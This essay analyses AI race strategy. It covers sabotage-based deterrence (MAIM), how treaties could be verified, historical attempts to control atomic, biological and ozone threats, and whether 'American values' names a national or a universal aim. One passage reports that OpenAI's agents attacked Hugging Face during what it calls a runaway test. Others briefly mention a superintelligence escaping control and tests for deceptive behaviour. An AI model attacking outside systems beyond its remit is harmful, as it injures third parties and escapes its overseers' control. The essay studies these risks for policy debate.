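Fear of attack might hold rivals back even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state that bids for dominance through AI to face sabotage by its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert tampering to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missile strikes on data centres.

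Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage an AI project before anyone can finish it, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their main trigger for sabotage would be a huge fleet of AI systems that develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. To make the threats less dangerous, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, keep discussing which projects they consider intolerable, and avoid hardening their own data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for AI dominance.

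This last recommendation conflicts with Aschenbrenner's demand for tight security, because MAIM works only while each side can still reach the other's projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja were answering several critics. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, also argues that the thresholds are unclear and hard to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably.

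Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to question whether China would dare to sabotage an American project. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

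A further objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. The threat therefore gives a determined government little reason to stop, especially if the attack might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection against sabotage is expensive and would slow the programme down, and that rivals could threaten the most dangerous methods so that developers choose safer ones. This is a reasonable argument that the threat of sabotage would slow development, but a weaker one that it would prevent superintelligence.

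Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis of MIRI argues fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. They say most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act much earlier, when an attack would be harder to justify.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learn over time to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. Every dispute over AI would then carry a risk of open war.

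Hendrycks and Khoja think critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence, and they are right that states would be tempted to sabotage one another even if no one had named the idea. But a government may make sabotage more likely by planning for it and announcing its threats. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not clearly distinguish between predicting MAIM and recommending it.

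### What inspectors would have to see

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to agreements with real inspections. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and what they are computing.

Large data centres are easier to locate because they use so much power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Aschenbrenner expects the largest future clusters to need 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average American electricity generation. No country could secretly build a cluster that size. Katzke and Futerman think satellites and other intelligence methods could find large projects without help from the country being inspected. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the biggest data centres give off too much heat to be built underground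 easily. Wildeford and Delaney are less confident, because developers may learn to hide data centres or spread one training run across many sites.

Satellites cannot show what a chip is computing. To check this, Katzke and Futerman suggest combining whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, and describe the research as early but promising. Neither paper identifies a system that rival states already use for this purpose.

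Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman use the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state must show enough to prove that it is complying, but if inspectors also learn about its other weapons, the state may think an arms race is safer than an agreement. Research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and the technology has not spread through the whole economy.

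General AI fails both tests, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on all AI would probably fail. They think superintelligence is different, because it would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. Governments could also keep those data centres separate from the ones their armed forces use, so inspectors would see fewer secrets.

This distinction is harder to make if AI systems do the research. Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers would be copies of a finished model, running on the same kind of chips used to serve customers. An inspector looking for one enormous training run might find nothing unusual. To notice an intelligence explosion, the inspector would need to know what the copies were working on, which companies and armies want to hide.

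Better training methods will also make the inspectors' job harder. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. They would draw less than 0.3 megawatts, which is within the power supply of a large commercial building. An agreement might slow this progress by limiting experiments, but Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

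A limit on chips and data centres therefore looks more feasible for some years than permanently. A temporary limit could still be very useful if researchers made progress on alignment in the meantime. Before it stopped working, governments would need to decide what should follow it.

### Who would control the inspectors

Even an agreement that worked might be dangerous, because an authority strong enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence might also be too strong for anyone to remove. The reader who answered Futerman in 2024 raised this possibility, and Futerman replied that it was far from obvious that permanent tyranny was more likely under global cooperation than under a national race.

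The form of an agreement affects who could end up controlling superintelligence. Under a ban, nobody would have it. Some of the proposals that Rendall and colleagues review would create an international monopoly on advanced AI research, which could eventually give a single organisation control of superintelligence. A race would give control to the winner. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of an American system would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

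Enforcement could also become more oppressive as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to build a banned system. Inspectors can visit large data centres without watching ordinary people. But if a few hundred chips were enough, they would have to search far more places, and governments might be drawn towards the universal surveillance that Bostrom imagined.

Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement to need little enforcement, because no state that understood it would gain from breaking it. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If leaders disagree about the danger, a lasting ban would probably need something closer to Yudkowsky's kind of agreement, and powerful countries would have to decide whose data centres to bomb.

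An expiry date or a right to withdraw would guard against a permanent authority. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a member to leave with three months' notice. But three months might be enough for a country to build superintelligence, so a similar provision could ruin an agreement to limit it.

A stable balance would also have a political drawback. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM could preserve the current distribution of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. A treaty would do much the same, and the Chinese Communist Party would stay in power. But without superintelligence, the Party would not have the obedient robot army that Aschenbrenner thinks could make its rule permanent, although weaker AI might still help it a lot with surveillance.

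### Steps that need less trust

Futerman considers the instability of treaties the best argument against his position, but he argues that even if a treaty would collapse, it does not follow that America should start a national race. Governments could still regulate AI through ordinary politics, manage it as a risk, or treat it as a danger to all humanity, all without signing an agreement to stop. Aschenbrenner would have to show that a race is better than these options too, and he hardly discusses them.

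Some forms of cooperation give neither side much reason to cheat. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so if American researchers learn how to align one, America has good reason to tell China. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if every attempt to limit AI fails. They suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums.

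The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI follow instructions also makes it more useful, including to an army. Governments would therefore have to choose carefully what to share. Tests for deceptive behaviour would probably be easier to hand over than a complete method for training obedient systems.

The United States and China have taken a modest step. Axios reported that after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

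Such a channel could help in an accident. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken a runaway test for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could have prevented retaliation. Neither government has to reveal its best models to use the channel, so it avoids most of the problems with inspections. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

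## What happened to earlier threats to all humanity

Governments have faced dangers to the whole species before, and Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner relies heavily on how they responded. He takes the history from Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist whose thesis was called "Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure". Sears defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*). He died five months later, before he could turn it into a book.

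### Sears's explanation

In a thesis, Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against threats to all humanity. According to the abstract, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world authority can act for humanity, so the great powers together determine whether states act. They can describe the danger as a threat to humanity's survival, which calls for shared restraint, or as a threat to the nation's survival, which calls for getting ahead of rivals. Sears found that when the national description prevails, leaders come to fear the rival more than the danger they share, and humanity goes unprotected.

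He thought the description that prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, what influential groups inside each country want, and what leaders personally believe about the danger.

Sears examined attempts to persuade states that all of humanity was at risk. He studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Futerman lists seven more that Sears covered in less detail: the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests), global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. By Sears's definition, an attempt fails if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger.

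Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, describes the results in a tribute, Belfield (2023), *Nathan Sears*. The great powers agreed to take extraordinary action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but did not agree on international control of atomic energy, climate change, nuclear prohibition, AI or biodiversity. Futerman adds the ozone hole to the successes but calls them only partial.

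### Atomic energy, 1944 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and start negotiating before an arms race began. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Other scientists on the Manhattan Project shared his fear of an arms race. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* describes how a movement for world control of nuclear energy began among them before the first test.

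After Hiroshima, proposals of this kind briefly became official American policy. The most detailed was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants including Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how it would have worked. Because the consultants did not trust inspections alone, they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the world's uranium and other bomb material and to run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread those plants across several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb. They were wrong, so part of the scheme would have failed even if the governments had trusted each other.

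Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a clear appeal to human survival. But he had changed the plan's terms so that violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the Soviet Union could not use its Security Council veto to prevent it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up very little in the early stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through and lost almost nothing.

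The Soviet Union responded within days by proposing that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, keep the veto, and punish violators under their own laws. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959.

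Much of this fits Sears's explanation. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and neither slowed its programme. Baruch's speech also shows that talking about humanity is not enough if the proposal protects a national monopoly.

Still, a different way of describing the bomb probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and conflicting interests around the world. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a 2026 summary of research that builds on Sears, adds that President Truman was only half persuaded of international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, Stalin might have rejected even a much more generous American offer.

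Calculations of national interest also helped produce the proposals for international control. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had been hawkish about the bomb but became more cooperative once he realised that it was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control may even need support from people who think in terms of power and national interest to become policy.

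### The atomic scientists and the security establishment

Futerman fears that if governments treat AGI as a matter of national security, they will stop listening to researchers who worry about safety. He argues that this happened to the atomic scientists. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman to consider his moral responsibilities before using the bomb on Japan. It went through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing.

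The scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak in public. They formed organisations, gave interviews and campaigned against a military-backed bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. So the scientists could still win an argument about who should control the technology, at least when it took place in public.

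Warnings of a danger to all humanity had less influence when the debate was secret. In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "a danger to humanity as a whole". Truman approved the programme three months later, and the public knew almost nothing about the debate until it was over. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

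But the security establishment kept listening to some scientists. Edward Teller, who wanted the hydrogen bomb, remained influential for decades and was still helping to persuade American officials of exaggerated Soviet abilities in the 1980s. A scientist's influence seems to have depended on whether their advice suited the contest with the Soviet Union. A secret government AI project would probably welcome a researcher who can make models harder to steal, but it might be less willing to listen to one who thinks the project should stop for six months.

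Futerman also thinks that the atomic scientists organised too late, after the Manhattan Project had ended and they had lost much of their access. People who worry about AGI have more money and started earlier, and some already hold positions in government. This makes him more hopeful that they could persuade governments to see AGI as a threat to everyone. The same advantages would make them useful allies for Aschenbrenner, which is why Futerman cares so much about whom they support.

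### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Ireland had been campaigning at the United Nations since 1958 for an agreement against the spread of the bomb, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968. Its preamble begins with the devastation that nuclear war would bring to "all mankind".

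Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. The other members promised not to build any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced that it was leaving. The treaty did much less to limit existing arsenals. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

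Aschenbrenner credits American power for this success, and a good deal of evidence supports him. West Germany and Japan had less need for nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to abandon their weapons programmes.

But American power alone does not explain the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States was the only country with the bomb when it proposed the plan in 1946. By 1968, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers could agree only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany. The treaty also required much less of the Soviet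 Union than the Baruch Plan had, since the Soviet Union could keep its weapons.

This does not fully fit Sears's explanation either. He counts non-proliferation as a partial success for concern about all humanity, and the great powers did reach a consensus. But each could accept the treaty without giving up anything it considered vital. They were protecting their own position from new rivals as well as protecting humanity from new nuclear powers. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) takes a stricter view than Sears and finds that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons as a threat to all humanity has succeeded so far.

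How much the treaty achieved depends on how far ahead one looks. The journal article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that relying on nuclear weapons leads to catastrophe in the long run. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure is about 39% over 50 years, 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. A government that expects to be in office for four years faces a risk of about 4%, and may reasonably consider other problems more urgent.

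The article's forum summary calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which rare but enormous dangers get too little attention. People alive now get most of whatever peace deterrence brings and leave much of the risk to other countries and later generations. The next generation then faces the same choice. On this view, the non-proliferation treaty succeeded for the people who signed it and may have saved many lives since, but it did not remove the danger to humanity's long-term future.

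### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American military to get rid of its stocks. He warned that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

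Nixon's decision also suited the United States. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its armed forces had found germ weapons slow and unpredictable. If the country had kept improving them, it might have shown poorer countries a cheap way to kill a great many Americans.

The treaty has no inspectors, and any inspectors would find it hard to know what to look for. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* quotes the treaty's first article, which covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It is illegal to grow anthrax for a bomb, but it may be legal for a laboratory to grow the same anthrax to test a vaccine.

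The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American programme and assumed the Americans were cheating as well.

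Belfield doubts that Sears should have counted the convention as a success, because the Soviet programme became the largest in history and the only one to approach nuclear weapons in destructive capacity. Sears's detailed study of the case covers 1968 to 1972 and ends with the signing, so it shows that great powers can agree to protect everyone, but not whether they keep the agreement.

The convention had some value. The United States destroyed its weapons, and no government today openly claims to have any. But the convention is a poor precedent for a superintelligence treaty without inspections, because the Soviet government joined in a public commitment to humanity while its own officials carried on as if they were in a race.

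### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. They warned that this could cause more skin cancer and damage plants. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

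In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of the main gases that destroy the ozone layer by the end of the century. Within a few years, they tightened this to a complete phase-out. Poorer countries got extra time and, later, money for the transition, and members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. The world has stopped using nearly all the chemicals the treaty covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s.

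Of the four cases, this clearly had the best result for humanity, and it is also the one in which national interests were closest to humanity's. American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more from lower rates of skin cancer than it would spend on replacing the gases, and that it would benefit overall even if it acted alone. Few companies made the gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Secretly continuing to use the gases would not have given any country a military advantage.

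Sears treats the ozone hole as a problem that people presented as a threat to human survival. Scientists did raise the alarm, but most of what followed looks like ordinary risk management. Environment ministries set targets, argued over costs and revised the rules as the science improved. The case therefore supports Futerman's secondary claim, that governments can do a lot without declaring an emergency, at least as well as it supports his main one.

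### Does the national framing cause the failure?

Futerman wrote that if Sears is right, national framings are "definitionally" dangerous, because Sears's definition of failure includes failing to deal with the threat. A reader objected that a definition cannot prove a fact about the world. Futerman admitted he had put it badly and said the question is whether the national framing causes the failure. He also found the definition unclear, since he could imagine states dealing with a threat effectively without agreeing that it endangered all of humanity.

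To answer the question, one has to judge whether leaders put humanity or the nation first without using the outcome as evidence. A historian who infers from continued bomb-building that leaders put the nation first can't then use that priority to explain the bomb-building. Baruch's plan shows how difficult this is to avoid. He presented it as serving humanity, but its terms put America first, and anyone who knows that the plan failed will be tempted to give more weight to the terms.

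Sears's ten cases are also not fully independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they share many of the same governments, rivalries and technical facts. Another is AI, whose outcome isn't known yet, so it would be circular to count it as a failure and then use the pattern to predict what will happen with AI. Belfield suggests adding the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union placed on missile defences, as an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. Each side accepted those limits largely to preserve its own ability to retaliate, so including them would make national security thinking look better.

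The biggest difficulty is that some threats are harder to control than others. If a weapon would give a large advantage to whoever secretly kept it, leaders are likely to think of their own nation first, and an agreement is likely to fail whatever they think. In an invented example that shows how misleading this can be, 50 threats are hard to control and 50 are easy. Leaders put the nation first in 80% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones. Protection fails at the same rates, and the framing has no effect on whether it fails.

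| | Hard cases | Easy cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation comes first | 40, of which 32 fail | 10, of which 2 fail | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| Humanity comes first | 10, of which 8 fail | 40, of which 8 fail | 16 of 50 | 32% |

In this example, the national framing has no effect on the chance of failure, but someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that it doubles that chance.

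Sears knew that framings have causes, and the balance of power is one of the three he gives. But a framing partly produced by circumstances can still have its own effect. The hydrogen bomb is probably better evidence for this than the Baruch Plan, because Truman had a real choice in 1950, and his advisers disagreed about it despite having the same facts. Some had proposed holding back and relying on existing atomic bombs to deter the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union was already working on its own hydrogen bomb, so it is far from certain that American restraint would have stopped the race.

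Treating the two framings as opposites is also a problem. Nixon and the supporters of the Montreal Protocol had national reasons for their actions, as did the United States and the Soviet Union when they backed the non-proliferation treaty. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points out that the two kinds of security are often intertwined, because a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilisation. Futerman would say that leaders tend to forget this once a contest begins, and the arms race after 1946 gives him some support. But the history suggests that successful agreements made it safe for nations to pursue their own interests, and it offers little evidence that leaders ever set those interests aside.

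Sears therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Futerman draws from him. Great powers usually seem to deal poorly with a shared danger when they fear each other more than the danger. But the cases do not show how much better they would have done if somebody had described the danger differently.

### Where AI resembles these cases

Baruch's offer resembles the one Aschenbrenner wants America to make. In both, the leading country proposes safety rules from a position of strength and asks its rival to trust it. The Soviet Union refused Baruch's offer and had its own bomb within about three years. Hatz says that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

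Aschenbrenner could answer that the American nuclear monopoly was never decisive. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs and could not have been sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whereas he expects superintelligence to leave a rival with no choice. The precedent is therefore mainly a warning about offers made before the leader's advantage is overwhelming, or by a leader who overestimates it.

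AI has also had no event like Hiroshima, after which everyone could see what the new technology did to a city. Several of the works Hatz reviews contrast the agreement that followed with today's disputes over whether AI is dangerous, though this contrast is easy to overstate. The forum summary points out that people in the 1940s also disagreed about whether the bomb threatened everyone, and that by the time most of them accepted that it did, armies and alliances had come to depend on the bomb.

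Non-proliferation worked partly because bomb material is rare, hard to make and radioactive. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, but the chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. A company that publishes its model weights also makes them available to every country at once, which cannot happen with a warhead. Extra nuclear weapons add little beyond a certain number, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. Without such a point, the United States and China may never reach the kind of balance that let the superpowers agree to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, though they may already have one if nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, as Fearon expects.

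Cheating on an AI treaty could be hard to detect, as it is under the Biological Weapons Convention, because much of the forbidden work looks like permitted work and a small group can do it in secret. Superintelligence would at first need huge data centres, which should make cheating easier to notice than it was in Soviet laboratories. But Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals could do without. AI is already valuable to armies and ordinary businesses, and much of it belongs to private companies, so no president could renounce it as easily.

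The ozone case would fit best if leaders believed a superintelligence would probably escape anyone's control. Each country would then harm itself by building one, much as Americans harmed themselves with their own spray cans. The comparison fails if leaders expect to control it. Superintelligence also has no obvious substitute, although companies could perhaps make a lot of money from weaker systems built for particular jobs.

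Aschenbrenner thinks the poor record of climate treaties is a bad sign for AI, because he considers climate change the easier problem. Futerman thinks AI is easier. To stop climate change, billions of people have to change how they travel, heat their homes and grow food, and the benefits take decades to arrive. A ban on training the most advanced models would directly affect only a few companies. He adds that AI companies have publicly warned that their products could cause human extinction, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did. But Futerman mostly compares how much people would have to give up, whereas Aschenbrenner is concerned that a country could gain decisive power over others by cheating on an AI treaty, which it could not do by secretly burning coal.

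The forum summary ends with an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that suggests how AI could become as hard to give up as the bomb. Competing companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, but if anyone reaches the top, the ladder explodes and kills everybody. Nobody knows which rung is the top. Each step may look like a reasonable gamble, especially to people who care more about the next few years than about later generations, and it gives the climbers more to lose by climbing down.

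## Whether a victory for American values is a national or a universal aim

Like Bernard Baruch's plan for the atomic bomb, Aschenbrenner's essay promises to protect everyone but puts America in charge. People who want "American values" to prevail can mean any of three things by it:

- The national aim is American power for Americans.
- The missionary aim is for everyone to live by American values, because those are the best.
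- The pluralist aim is to keep institutions in which many values can compete, because nobody knows which are right. America matters only because it has such institutions.

Supporters of each of the three aims can back the same chip controls and security rules, so it is rarely possible to tell from the policies they support today which aim they hold. They would disagree once America had won, or if another country seemed about to win.

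Many writers mix national and universal aims without noticing. Shen and Kessler (2024), in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a report for the Washington think tank Third Way, list the values they find in President Biden's AI order. The list includes American global leadership alongside free speech, privacy and pluralism, although leadership is the only one of the four that countries cannot all have at once.

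### What Aschenbrenner says he wants

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner professes the pluralist aim. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and borrows Oliver Wendell Holmes's line that time "has upset many fighting faiths". Holmes wrote it in 1919, dissenting from a Supreme Court ruling that upheld long prison sentences for people who had distributed radical leaflets. He thought people should let ideas compete because so many confident beliefs have collapsed. Aschenbrenner extends this reasoning to whole societies, and trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors.

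Suppose exactly one of ten moral outlooks is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A ruler who permanently locks one in has a 90% chance of choosing a wrong one. A society that can change its mind may start with the wrong outlook and still find the right one later.

This argument needs a further premise, that competition tends to favour better values. It might instead favour values that spread easily because their believers have more children or own more persuasive AI. The abolition of slavery suggests that open argument can correct terrible errors, but in America abolition also took a civil war. Pluralism is still likely to be the better choice even if competition improves values only slightly, because lock-in prevents any improvement.

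Elsewhere he sounds much more like a nationalist. In the closing chapter of Situational Awareness, he demands that America control the core infrastructure for AGI and that American AI companies "must put the national interest first".

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman counts words in Aschenbrenner's essay to show where its emphasis lies. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six. Of seven uses of "existential", he finds only one that clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to a race with China. I would not put much weight on these counts, because anyone who proposes American power as a means of protecting everyone will write mostly about American power.

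If pluralism is the goal, an AI company should help the government only as far as that serves pluralism. Suppose a president asks an American company to cripple a French rival so that no ally can ever challenge the United States. The attack might serve the national interest, but it clearly would not serve pluralism. Under Aschenbrenner's rule for AI companies, the company should help. He might say that a free country's real interest lies in having free and capable allies, but that relies on a particular view of the national interest, which the officials who give the orders may not share.

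### An ideology for everyone

Futerman considers the possibility that Aschenbrenner wants to protect the whole world, and suggests calling that position "inclusive universalism", meaning an ideology that seeks to improve the world for everyone. His examples are liberalism, communism, Christianity and Islam. A doctrine of racial supremacy can also include plans for the whole planet, but most people have no equal place in them.

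The idea goes back to Buzan and Wæver, who ask in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* how the inclusive and exclusive elements of different universalisms interact. They observe that countries with the same ideology do not always recognise each other as partners. Liberal democracies tend to see one another as alike, but fascist states see one another as different because each cares about its own nation. Each communist state tends to regard itself as the only true representative of communism.

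The missionary aim fits Futerman's label best. The pluralist aim is also meant to benefit everyone, but it prescribes a way of living with disagreement more than a set of answers. It still isn't neutral, because a community that believes the state must enforce one faith could practise that faith in a pluralist world but not impose it on its neighbours, and so would lose something it cares about.

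Futerman argues that an inclusive universalism easily becomes ordinary national securitisation in practice, and he points to the Cold War. In 1953 the United States and Britain helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had nationalised the country's oil, and strengthened the Shah's rule. American officials justified this as defending the free world, but it left Iranians less free. Yet American troops also protected West Germany while it built a stable democracy, and in both countries the United States was trying to contain the Soviet Union.

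### Three tests

Imagining situations in which American power and pluralism come apart is a better way of separating the aims than counting words.

| | National aim | Missionary aim | Pluralist aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another democracy builds superintelligence first | a defeat, though a mild one if the winner is an ally | good, as far as the winner shares American values | as good as an American victory, if the winner's institutions are as open |
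| The United States stops being free | America should still win | stop helping America | stop helping America |
| A Chinese-led project credibly commits to pluralism | a defeat | disappointing, but American values could still spread | acceptable, and better than an American project without such a commitment |

If Britain built superintelligence first, an American nationalist would want Washington to take over the project or at least get a share of it. Someone with the missionary aim would be mostly pleased, but might worry about Britain's narrower protection of free speech. A pluralist would ask whether British courts, elections and newspapers could restrain whoever controlled the system. Aschenbrenner could probably accept this outcome, because he often writes of "democratic allies" and "the free world". When he demands American control of the infrastructure, he is warning against control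 by a dictator in the Middle East. But he never says he would accept a British victory, and his slogan is that the United States must win.

If the United States stopped being free, even the national aim would be harder to interpret, because a dictator's power might do little for ordinary Americans. Under either of the other aims, people should stop helping the American project and perhaps try to slow it down. That could be very difficult by then, because a government that had already moved the research, chips and weights into guarded sites would not need its critics' cooperation. A pluralist therefore has a reason to set conditions before the crisis, such as giving allied governments a say over how the system is used. Aschenbrenner names no condition under which America should stop leading.

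The Chinese case depends almost entirely on the word "credibly". A promise by Xi Jinping would not be enough. A credible project might give foreign inspectors permanent access and build the system so that it could not act without the agreement of several countries. If China did this while the American project answered only to the president, a consistent pluralist would have to prefer the Chinese one. Many Americans would find that hard to accept, which suggests either that they are less committed to pluralism than they think or that they don't believe Beijing could credibly commit to it.

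The second explanation is reasonable, but it also applies to the US government. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone will find it difficult to resist "the terrible temptation" to crush opposition with superintelligence, and he only hopes that America's constitutional tradition will prevail. Anyone who asks China for inspectors and shared control should ask the United States for similar safeguards.

### Would a victory spread the values?

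All this assumes that the winner's values would shape the future. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, describes three accounts of how they could, and thinks American leaders rely too much on the one he calls breakaway dominance. In this account, the country with the best AI gains so much power that its values spread without any special effort, as British law, language and institutions did after the industrial revolution.

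Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, doubts that either country will get far enough ahead. Chinese companies usually trail by months and charge much less, and America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also thinks researchers increasingly doubt a sudden takeoff, but his view dates from June 2026, before Amodei warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The British example has a separate problem, which is that a dominant country can export its institutions without its freedoms. India had English courts and railways long before Indians could choose their government.

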